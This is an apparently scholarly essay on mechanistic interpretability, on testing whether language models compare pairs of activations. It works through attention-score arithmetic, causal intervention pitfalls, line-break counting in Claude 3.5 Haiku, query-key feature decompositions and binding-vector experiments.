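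A transfer can also involve a whole arrangement of activations. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) took the relational structure from one context in several Llama and Qwen language models, adapted it to another context by an orthogonal transformation, and measured the causal effect. An orthogonal transformation is a rotation or reflection, so it preserves every distance and angle within the structure. If later processing responds appropriately to the transplanted structure, the arrangement is usable in more than one context. To show that the network compares activations when it uses the arrangement, researchers would still need to change activations one at a time, because a transplant changes many together.

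### Which relation, and how large a change?

In the first example, a and b had the same direction, the same position and a dot product of 1. The return to 1 in the fourth run therefore does not reveal which relation the reader used. Different joint interventions preserve different relations, which makes it possible to tell them apart. Take the pair (1, 0) and (1, 1):

| Change to both activations | Dot product | Distance | Angle | Offset |
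|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 45° | (0, 1) |
| Add (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 27° | (0, 1) |
| Double every coordinate | 4 | 2 | 45° | (0, 2) |
| Turn by 90° anticlockwise | 1 | 1 | 45° | (−1, 0) |

If only the doubling changes the output, distance is the only one of the four candidates that fits. If only the addition changes it, the angle fits. If the addition and the doubling change it but the turn does not, the dot product fits. If the turn and the doubling change it but the addition does not, the offset fits. This procedure can only identify relations on the list of candidates, so the list should include the plausible alternatives.

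The output might also change just because the experimenter moved an activation a long way. In the first example, replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) moves a point by about 1.41 units. A standard precaution is to move the same activations by the same amount in random directions and see how often the output changes as much. If random changes affect the output as much as the planned ones, the effect is little evidence that the output depends on the relation.

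However, random changes are a weak control in a large activation space. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at a right angle to any direction chosen beforehand, so random changes may miss everything later layers respond to. Almost any change in a direction those layers do respond to would then look special by comparison.

A better control moves both activations by the planned amount but breaks the relation. In the example, it could pair a′ = (0, 1) with (0, −1) instead of b′. Both replacements are still 1.41 units from the original (1, 0), but they point in opposite directions. The dot-product reader gives −1 instead of 1, while the conjunction and additive readers give 0 for either pair.

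A null result can be as misleading as a positive one. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) treats the causal influence of a structure in activation space as the product of three factors. Capacity is how sensitive the output is to movement along the structure. Responsiveness is how readily the model can express a concept in the current context, and alignment is how well the structure matches the model's representation of that concept in that context. Across four families of language models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of an intervention by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could cause an intervention meant to promote a concept to suppress it.

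That work concerns individual concepts, not relations between activations. But if the influence of relations depends on context in the same way, a relation could have no effect on the output in one prompt and a large effect in another. An experimenter should therefore run the test on inputs where comparing the two things would help with the task.

### When to intervene

Changing two activations can reveal that a network compares them only if the change comes before the comparison. Shea's simplified circuit for the eyes subtracts a firing rate of 22 from a firing rate of 30, which gives a rate of 8. Raising the 30 to 40 before the subtraction changes the result to 18, but raising it afterwards leaves the result at 8. An experimenter who raised it afterwards could wrongly conclude that the difference between the rates has no effect.

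Intervening late in a transformer can produce an even more misleading pattern. Suppose the tenth layer compares a and b and stores the answer in the activation at a's position. After that layer, the experimenter replaces this activation with one from a run whose answer was "no". The four outputs are then 1, 0, 1 and 0. Changing b has no effect and the interaction term is zero, so the network appears to depend on a alone, even though the activation at a's position already contains the result of comparing a with b.

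Running the test at every layer helps to locate the comparison, but the last layer at which changing b matters is not necessarily the layer where the comparison happens. Williams thinks it possible that attention combines information from both activations into one list of numbers, which the feed-forward part then compares. In that case, changing the activation at b's own position between the two steps would not affect the comparison, even though it had not yet happened. The experimenter would have to change b's contribution to the combined list.

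If the experimenter intervenes too early, intermediate layers can change a relation that the intervention preserved. Suppose a layer doubles the second coordinate of each activation before a later layer takes their dot product. If both activations start as (1, 0), the result is 1. If the experimenter changes both to (0, 1), their dot product is still 1, but the doubling turns them into (0, 2) and the result is 4. To avoid this, the experimenter has to either intervene just before the comparison or define the relation so that it accounts for the intermediate step.

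### Activations the network never normally produces

All these tests rely on the assumption that the network processes edited activations the same way it processes ordinary ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common methods often violate this assumption.

Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 units from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) for which swapping coordinates between activations in the shape never produces an activation outside it.

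Grant and colleagues also tested three methods on real language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, as in an earlier experiment on how models link names to attributes. Another passes the activation through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds it from learned features. The third performs an interchange intervention on a part of the activation selected by training. They measured the results with the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. With each method, the edited activations were further from ordinary activations than ordinary activations were from each other. They point out that this does not mean conclusions from these methods are wrong.

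Some departures make no difference. If later layers read only the first coordinate, changing the second to 1,000 leaves the output as it was. In other cases an unusual activation triggers processing that ordinary inputs never trigger. Grant and colleagues give an example with a small circuit that takes four numbers and has three hidden units:

- u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- u₂ = h₂ − 0.5
- u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

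The circuit replaces any negative result with zero and adds the three results. A total above zero means class A. The ordinary activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both have a total of 0.

An experimenter might try to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class B activation then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and scores 0.5. This changes the answer without using the mechanism that normally produces it, because the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero for all four ordinary activations. Moving the edited activation to the nearest point between the two ordinary class A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0.

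Such effects can also go unnoticed if an experimenter tries only a few contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with an extra number that represents the context. The edited activation still leads to class A while this number is below 0.75, but it leads to a third class when the number is between 0.75 and 1. The context would not normally produce that class at those values.

Another of their examples is especially relevant to relations. A layer computes

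y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and decides by the sign of y. In ordinary activations h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and have no influence. For (1, 1, 1, 1), y is 1. Changing h₂ alone to 3 makes y equal to −1 and reverses the decision. If the experimenter then changes h₁ to 3 as well, y returns to 1. A single intervention changes the decision and a relation-preserving change restores it, as though the layer relied on the difference between h₁ and h₂. In normal operation that difference is always zero and explains nothing about why the layer decides one way or the other.

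Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. Their example concerns two parts of one activation, but the same arithmetic would apply to two separate activations. The experimenter should therefore check that a relation varies across ordinary inputs, and that the output varies with it, before concluding that the network uses it.

The four-condition test has a related weakness. If a and b come from one run and a′ and b′ from another, the unmixed pairs are ordinary combinations, but the mixed pairs (a′, b) and (a, b′) may never occur normally. A network that failed on every strange combination would then produce 1, 0, 0 and 1 without comparing the activations. Checking each activation separately would not reveal the problem, because each could be ordinary by itself. The experimenter also needs mixed pairs in which the relation holds and unmixed pairs in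 which it does not. If the output follows the relation in those cases too, the strangeness of the combinations cannot explain the result.

To keep edited activations closer to ordinary ones, Grant and colleagues use an additional training objective, the counterfactual latent loss. It applies to interchange interventions in which a training procedure learns which part of an activation to replace. For each edit, the experimenter finds ordinary activations that already have the values the edited one is supposed to have, and takes their average. If ĥ is the edited activation and h* is that average, the loss is

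½ × (distance between ĥ and h*)² − ½ × (cosine of the angle between them).

The loss is smallest when the two coincide. Adding it to the usual training objective favours edits that produce the intended behaviour and resemble ordinary activations.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this loss a small weight brought edited activations closer to ordinary ones without making the interventions less accurate. Grant and colleagues also tested a modified version of the loss on a small network with artificial data in ten classes. Training with the modified version alone, instead of the usual objective, reduced the Earth Mover's Distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, edits that stayed closer to ordinary activations tended to work better on classes outside their training data.

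Grant and colleagues caution that keeping an edit closer to ordinary activations does not guarantee that it avoids abnormal processing, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. They recommend that experimenters report how far their edits depart from ordinary activations and test the same edits in different contexts. The loss compares one edited activation with one average, so using it for a joint intervention would require averages from inputs in which both activations occur together in the intended relation.

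## How attention compares two activations

A transformer's attention is the natural place to look for comparisons between activations at different positions, because its central formula takes two activations and returns one number. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate that number for any pair.

The attention part consists of several heads, which work side by side and have separate weights. To determine how much information position i receives from position j, a head turns the activation at i into a shorter list called the query and the activation at j into another called the key. It does this by multiplying each activation by a matrix, a grid of weights in which every row produces one number of the new list. The score for the pair is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each:

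s(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d.

Combining the two matrices into one, M = W_Qᵀ W_K, gives the same score in a shorter form (the raised T means that rows and columns have changed places):

s(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d.

This expands to a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one number from xᵢ by one from xⱼ. The entries of M are the weights.

A function called softmax then converts the scores for position i into weights that add up to 1:

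w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights, because adding 10 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. A third matrix extracts information from each activation, and the head mixes this information in proportion to the weights.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Moving xᵢ may therefore change its score with every other activation and still leave the weights unchanged, if all the scores change by the same amount. The weight on position j can also fall even if neither xᵢ nor xⱼ moves, because the score for a third position rises. An experimenter should therefore record the scores as well as the weights.

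Part of an attention score may not depend on the relation between the two activations. Many models add a bias, a fixed vector, to each query and key. The score is then the sum of a term that depends on both activations, one that depends only on xᵢ, one that depends only on xⱼ, and a constant. Softmax cancels the constant and the term that depends only on xᵢ, since they are the same for every j. The term that depends only on xⱼ remains, and it can make a head give high weights to names, for example, whatever the activation at position i.

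*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates such effects by dividing each query and key into an average and a remainder. If a query is 2 + 1 and a key is 3 − 1, with the average first in each case, their product is

(2 + 1)(3 − 1) = 6 − 2 + 3 − 1 = 6.

The −2 comes from the average query and this key's remainder, so it measures how high the head scores this key in general. Only the final −1, the product of the two remainders, is specific to the pair. The interaction term used with the four-condition test isolates the same kind of contribution. For attention scores it equals (a − a′)ᵀM(b − b′)/√d, because all terms that depend on only one activation cancel.

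### The relation depends on the matrix

If M leaves activations as they are, the score is an ordinary dot product. Training can produce very different matrices. Two simple ones are

- a quarter turn, M = [0, −1; 1, 0], which rotates xⱼ by 90 degrees anticlockwise before the dot product;
- M = diag(1, 0), which keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by zero.

The table leaves out the division by √d.

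| xᵢ | xⱼ | Distance | Score with ordinary dot product | Score with quarter turn | Score with diag(1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | about 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | about 1.41 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 5) | 3 | 11 | −3 | 1 |

With the quarter turn, identical activations score 0 and perpendicular ones can score 1. Swapping the two activations in the second row gives −1, so their order matters. For activations of length 1, the score is cos(θ − 90°), where θ is the anticlockwise angle from xⱼ to xᵢ, so it is highest when xᵢ lies a quarter turn anticlockwise from xⱼ. A matrix that rotates by some other angle gives the highest scores to pairs separated by that angle.

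With diag(1, 0), the first and last pairs both score 1, although the activations in one pair are identical and those in the other are 3 units apart. The second coordinates could differ by 3,000 without changing the score. A researcher who measured distances in this space would mostly be measuring differences that don't affect the head's score.

The matrix also determines which joint interventions preserve the relation. Turning both activations by the same angle never changes the score of the quarter-turn head. But if both start at (1, 0), turning them by 90 degrees lowers the score of the diag(1, 0) head from 1 to 0. In general, replacing xᵢ with Axᵢ and xⱼ with Bxⱼ preserves every score if AᵀMB = M.

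Under some conditions attention does respond to distance. When the score is an ordinary dot product,

xᵢ · xⱼ = ½|xᵢ|² + ½|xⱼ|² − ½(distance)².

The first term is the same for every j, so softmax cancels it. If all the activations xⱼ have the same length, the second term cancels as well, and the weights depend only on the distances.

Every head with a nonzero M is sensitive to xᵢᵀMxⱼ, even an untrained head with random weights. We therefore learn little from this sensitivity about whether a model uses the structure a researcher has found. Shea requires the relation to exist independently of later processing, so an informative hypothesis has to specify it without referring to the head's own weights.

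### Can other networks compare activations?

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention heads are powerful because they let the network use information in the relations between activations. He contrasts them with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress what they have read into a single list of numbers, the hidden state. In his view, recurrent networks lack an operation like the dot product for computing relations between the items.

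Mallory also defends the distinction between analog and structural representation against Maley. He separates the number of dimensions along which a medium can vary from the dimensions to which operations on it are sensitive. In the simple case of the diag(1, 0) head, the activations vary along two dimensions, but the head is sensitive to only one. Adding a third dimension to the activations would not make the head sensitive to any new relation unless M also changed.

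His claim about architecture is easier to test. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, studied a feed-forward network with one hidden layer that receives two lists of numbers, a and b, side by side and judges whether they are the same. They first constructed a solution by hand. For lists of two numbers, the four hidden units calculate a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, and replace negative results with zero. Their sum is

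|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|,

which is 0 for identical lists and 7 for (3, 4) and (6, 8). This is a measure of distance, and the network calculates it without multiplying a by b. Adding the same amount to both lists leaves it unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues then trained networks of this type on random lists of ten numbers and tested them on lists that were not in the training data. The best configuration did better than chance almost immediately and needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. The trained networks must have learned something that works for new pairs, because a table of stored answers could not have produced this result. The result does not show that they found the hand-built solution.

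The result depends on how the lists encode objects. If each object has its own unit, which is 1 for that object and 0 for every other, a new object's unit is always 0 during training. Training therefore never changes the weights from that unit, and the network's response to the new object depends on untrained weights.

Whether a given architecture learns sameness as a general relation can also depend on how it is trained. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) develops a mathematical theory of how feed-forward networks learn to judge whether two things are the same. In "rich" learning, training substantially changes the network's internal features, and the network learns efficiently and is unaffected by irrelevant details of the inputs. In "lazy" learning, the features change little, and the network needs exhaustive training and remains sensitive to those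 details.

For recurrent networks, the evidence from Geiger and colleagues is less direct. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on sequences of the form ABA, and it learned to continue new sequences in the same pattern. But the network only has to remember the first item to produce the final A. It does not need to compare A with B, except perhaps to avoid choosing the same item twice.

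Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, provide a stronger counterexample. They show that recurrent networks with linear recurrent layers and multiplicative gates, which multiply one internal signal by another, can exactly implement linear attention. This is a version of attention without softmax, in which the output is a sum of values vⱼ, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query. The sum can be regrouped:

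Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q.

The part in brackets does not contain the query, so a network can build it up one item at a time. If the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their values are 10 and 20, the running total is (10, 20). A later query of (0, 1) retrieves 20, the same result as comparing the query with each key in turn. Zucchet and colleagues also found that recurrent networks developed this construction when trained on simple tasks that require learning from examples in the input.

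Mallory is right that attention has a dot product built in, while networks without attention have to build a comparison from simpler steps. But those networks can still use relations between activations. In a transformer, even a comparison in the feed-forward layers depends on attention to first bring information about both activations to one position.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

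*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces a comparison of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, using text whose lines have a maximum width, as in many emails and source-code files. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the last line, which ends "also called", has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model produces a line break. In a matching prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model produces it.

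The model receives tokens that don't show how many characters they contain. To predict line breaks, it has to work out the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines. To study how it does this, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

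When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe could still read the count from activations after an early layer with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect).

The activations at the newline tokens that end each line represent the line's width on a similar curve. Attention therefore compares the count in the activations at the current token with the width in the activations at an earlier newline.

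Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that make this comparison. They trained one set of 150 probes for the possible counts and another for the possible widths, which gave them a direction in activation space for every value. Before a boundary head's matrices act on them, the directions for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then the reported cosine is only about 0.25. After multiplication by the head's query and key matrices, the cosine peaks close to 1, when the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

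The boundary head shifts one curve relative to the other, as the rotation matrix does with the points in the table, so that a particular difference between count and width produces a high score. If that difference is 5, the head responds strongly to 45 characters on a line of 50 and to 95 characters on a line of 100, which is the systematic pattern that Shea's definition requires.

The curves also explain why the model does not store each quantity as a single number. M could then only multiply the two numbers and scale the result. A count of 45 on a line of 50 would give 2,250, while a count of 60 on a line of 100 would give 6,000, although the second line is much further from its end. If the model instead placed each count and width on a circle, at one degree per character, a rotation could make the score

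cos(width − count − 5°).

This is 1 for both 45 out of 50 and 95 out of 100. It is still 0.82 for 60 out of 100, so a circle separates these cases only weakly. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more, which makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart.

One head alone does not distinguish all the relevant distances from the end. The boundary head that Gurnee and colleagues examined first gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets and respond most at other distances. The sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances.

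### What the line-breaking interventions establish

Gurnee and colleagues tested the character count with an ablation and a replacement. In the ablation, they set the dimensions that carry the count to zero at one early layer, and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random dimensions. Ablating the count dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

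For the replacement, they used the aluminum prompt. At the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count c:

new activation = old activation − μ(original) + μ(c).

Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The combined output of the boundary heads carries an estimate of how many characters remain, and replacing that estimate also controlled whether the model predicted a line break.

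These experiments show that the model uses the count and the estimate of remaining characters. A model with a fixed limit of 50 would also respond to a changed count, so the experiments alone do not show that the model compares the count with the width. The evidence for a comparison is that the heads' weights align the two curves across many widths, and that the heads' attention to the newline varies with the number of characters remaining.

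The four-condition test requires changing the count and the width together, which the interventions did not do. Raising the width from 50 to 60 at the newline should make room for "aluminum", and also raising the count from 42 to 52 should bring the line break back. This prediction follows clearly from the alignment in the weights.

Another experiment changed the text instead of the activations, so it avoids using activations that the network never normally produces. Some heads involved in counting normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in records of changes to computer code they attend to the characters "@@". Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

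They also tried inserting 180 two-character sequences. The original probability of a line break was 0.79, and most insertions reduced it only moderately. The few that reduced it sharply were mostly symbols from computer code, and the size of the drop correlated with how much the insertion diverted the heads' attention. This supports the account of where the counting heads get their information, although inserting characters can affect other parts of the model too.

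In the last step, the model makes a different kind of comparison, between the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word, which are both available at one position by then. Late in the model, the two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so adding their representations keeps them separate, and a flat boundary can divide the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. Such a boundary, fitted to average activations, achieved an AUC of 0.91 on real text, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen line end above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. Like the difference reader in the four-condition example, this step can compare two quantities without multiplying them.

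T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* later applied the line-wrapping set-up to openly available models and found features that respond most at particular positions in a line, as in Haiku. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer while it learned to predict line breaks. Ablating the dimensions for the character count had no effect early in training, but began to have one as the curve formed, at about the time the model started to predict line breaks accurately. However, that model learned from text with a fixed line width, so it could have succeeded by checking whether the count had reached a certain value. Its dependence on the curve is therefore weaker evidence of a comparison between two activations than Haiku's adjustment to many widths.

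### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Gurnee and colleagues already knew which two quantities they were looking for when they examined the boundary heads, but for most heads, researchers do not know what a high attention score reflects. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 address this by splitting the score into smaller contributions.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to express each activation as a sum of features, which are directions that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a colour. If xᵢ is a sum of features uₘ with strengths αₘ, and xⱼ is a sum with strengths βₙ, then

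s(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ αₘβₙ(uₘᵀMuₙ)/√d + other terms.

The other terms come from biases and from whatever the features don't capture. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the factor uₘᵀMuₙ/√d depends only on the weights. Researchers can therefore calculate it before giving the model any text. The strengths then determine how much each pair contributes on a particular input.

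Suppose "yellow" has strength 2 at one position, "banana" has strength 3 at another, and the factor for the pair is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the text contains "red" instead of "yellow", at the same strength, and the factor for "red" and "banana" is −0.4, the new pair lowers the score by 2.4.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. In some heads, which they call concordance heads, pairing yellow with banana raised the attention score and pairing red with banana lowered it. In discordance heads, the effects were reversed. To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of both kinds of head. The concordance heads then gave less weight to the banana token, the discordance heads gave it more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

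The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23. This suggests that they respond to whether two things fit together, and not only to bananas and colours. The colour intervention changed only one side of the pair, so a further test would be to replace the banana with a red fruit as well and see whether the answer returns to "Yes".

Another experiment separates the score from the information a head carries. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". Kamath and colleagues removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys at "Sally", but left them in place for every other purpose. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally", so these features affect the prediction through the scores. The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's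 heads for this, partly, they suspect, because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

This result could still reflect a general preference for such names. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found matches between features of the two activations, but also a contribution from the query's bias paired with features for names. The bias does not change with the query's activation, so that contribution does not depend on a relation between the two activations.

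Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a property that the researcher chooses. They collect queries with keys that match on this property and with keys that do not. For each pair they multiply every number in the query by every number in the key, which gives a grid of products. They average the grids within each group and subtract one average from the other:

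ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matches − average of qkᵀ for mismatches.

Suppose the first number in both lists is +1 or −1 depending on the property, and the second is unrelated noise. The product of the first numbers averages 1 for matches and −1 for mismatches, while the other products average 0. Subtracting the mismatch averages from the match averages gives 2 in one cell of the grid and 0 elsewhere, which identifies the dimension that carries the match. In larger grids, a standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the corresponding directions.

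Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads that they had trained to find an item by matching two hidden properties. They swapped the relevant parts of the correct key and a randomly chosen one. When they swapped the parts for both properties, all the attention moved to the other item. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect.

They then applied the method to two openly available language models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, one such head used five dimensions to match items to five categories, and swapping the keys' values in those dimensions moved attention from items in the requested category to items in another. A fixed preference for one kind of key would not explain this, because the requested category varied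 between prompts. Swapping five random dimensions had a much smaller effect. Some attention stayed on the original items, so the head must also respond to other properties.

The choice of property limits what this method can find. In the small heads, the method also recovered the wrong number of dimensions when the two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, because the head stored them in overlapping directions. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) instead presents methods for identifying the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

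All of these decompositions still require softmax. Kamath and colleagues note that explaining a high score does not fully explain the attention pattern, which also depends on why the other positions scored lower. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so M changes with the number of tokens between them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the weights, rather than the activations, into components and calculating each component pair's contribution separately for every head and every gap between positions. A pair of activations that scores highly when the tokens are adjacent may score differently when they are fifty apart, so an experimenter who compares pairs should keep the gap the same.

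## Matching two activations: linked names and same-or-different judgments

Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a language model has to link Bob to Thailand. This link comes only from the prompt, not from the model's weights, so the model has to create it in its activations as it processes the text. Researchers call this the binding problem.

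The link could take at least two forms. The activation at "Thailand" could encode that this country goes with Bob. Alternatively, the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand" could each carry a label meaning roughly "second pair", and later layers could select the country whose label matches Bob's. In that case, the model depends on a relation between the two activations, because neither label gives the answer by itself.

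### Labels on names and countries

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use matching labels. On their account, an activation is the sum of a part for the word and a part for the label:

activation at the kth name = vector for the name + nₖ

activation at the kth country = vector for the country + cₖ

They call nₖ and cₖ binding vectors. The two need not be equal, because the model only has to link n₂ to c₂, and a head's query and key matrices could align them.

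Two preliminary experiments on the language model LLaMA-30b supported this account. In one, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activation at the first country with the activation at the first country in a text about different people. If the new country was Italy, the model placed Alice in Rome. The activation for Italy therefore cannot have been tied to the name of the person in its own text. In the other experiment, they altered the position information so that the model processed the two names as if they had changed places. Its answers hardly changed, which suggests that the label is part of the activation and does not depend on the word's position.

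They estimated the differences between the binding vectors because they could not measure the vectors directly. In each of 500 samples, they subtracted the activation at the first country from the activation at the second, then averaged the results. Since any country can come first or second, the parts of the activations that represent the countries themselves cancel out, and the average is close to c₂ − c₁. The same procedure for names gives n₂ − n₁.

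Adding c₂ − c₁ to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's swaps the labels but leaves the countries in place. For example, if c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1). Adding it to c₁ gives (0, 1), and subtracting it from c₂ gives (1, 0).

For simplicity, suppose the names have the same two labels as the countries, and the model picks the country whose label has the higher dot product with Bob's. Bob's label is (0, 1), so Thailand scores 1 and France scores 0. If we swap the countries' labels, France scores 1 and the model answers "Paris". If we then swap the names' labels too, Bob and Thailand both have (1, 0), and the model answers "Bangkok" again.

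Feng and Steinhardt ran all four conditions on LLaMA-30b. They scored each answer against the original text, so the correct city for Bob was always Bangkok. As a control, they repeated the swaps with random vectors of the same length.

| Labels swapped on | Accuracy, first name | Accuracy, second name | With random vectors, first name | With random vectors, second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 | | |
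| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The accuracies for the first name are almost exactly 1, 0, 0, 1, as expected if the process depends only on whether the labels match. If the model had checked each label separately, swapping both would not have restored the original answers.

The accuracies near 0 also rule out a simpler explanation, that the model fails whenever an edit produces an unusual combination of activations. That kind of failure would make the model choose between the two cities at random and score about 0.5. Instead, it almost always gave the other person's city, as expected from the new labels.

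The restored accuracy after the double swap is better evidence than the results with random vectors, because the double swap was a larger edit, made in directions that certainly matter.

### New labels and other tasks

With only two labels, a model could still produce this pattern from stored rules, such as "label 1 goes with label 1". Feng and Steinhardt tested whether other labels would work in the smaller LLaMA-13b. They first removed the difference between the two pairs' labels, which reduced accuracy to chance. Then they gave each pair a new label made from a weighted mixture of the estimated differences, sometimes with negative weights.

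Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two pairs received similar labels, but became consistently high when the labels were far enough apart, even for mixtures well outside the range of the original labels. A short list of stored rules would not explain this. The result also suggests that the comparison is graded, since labels become easier to tell apart as the distance between them grows. However, each name received the partner of its country's label, so the experiment varied how far apart the pairs were, but not how closely a name matched its own country.

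Binding vectors estimated on one task also worked on another. In a version with three people, where chance accuracy was 0.33, label differences estimated on the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88. Differences from a task about who likes which fruit gave 0.80, those from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and random differences gave 0.31. The swaps were more effective in larger models within the LLaMA and Pythia families.

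The pattern held when the model had to reason further from the link. In one task, the prompt also listed the favourite colour of the person living in each of several cities, and the question was which colour Elizabeth liked. LLaMA-65b had to go from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to a colour. For the first name, its accuracy fell from 0.73 to about 0.25 after either swap alone, but was 0.71 after both.

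Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model did not match labels. In two texts, they gave Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, two lettered options for classifying film reviews, "Negative" and "Positive". "Negative" came first in both texts, but its letter was C in one and A in the other. Copying the activations at the end of the word "Negative" from one text to the other almost completely changed which letter the model gave. A label for "first pair" would have been identical in both texts, so the copied activations must have contained the letter itself. Because one activation held both the option and its letter, the model did not need to match two separate activations.

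### Pointers in stories about beliefs

Feng and Steinhardt's swaps show that the labels have to match, but not where in the model the comparison happens. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the process through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds.

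They propose that the model solves this with a "lookback". Each character and container has a label for whether it came first or second. The model copies these labels to the activation at the drink, where they form an address, and through the question to the last position in the text, where they form a pointer. Attention then compares the pointer with the addresses and retrieves information from the drink whose address matches.

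This account predicts the effect of changing the labels at their source, on the characters and containers. If the drinks' activations stay fixed, only the pointer changes, and the model should choose the wrong drink. If the model recomputes them, the pointer and the address both change and should match again. The table gives the predictions for the question of what Carla believes the cup contains.

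| Labels changed | Pointer from the question | Address at "coffee" | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | second | second | coffee |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks fixed | first | second | beer |
| Drinks only | second | first | beer |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks recomputed | first | first | coffee |

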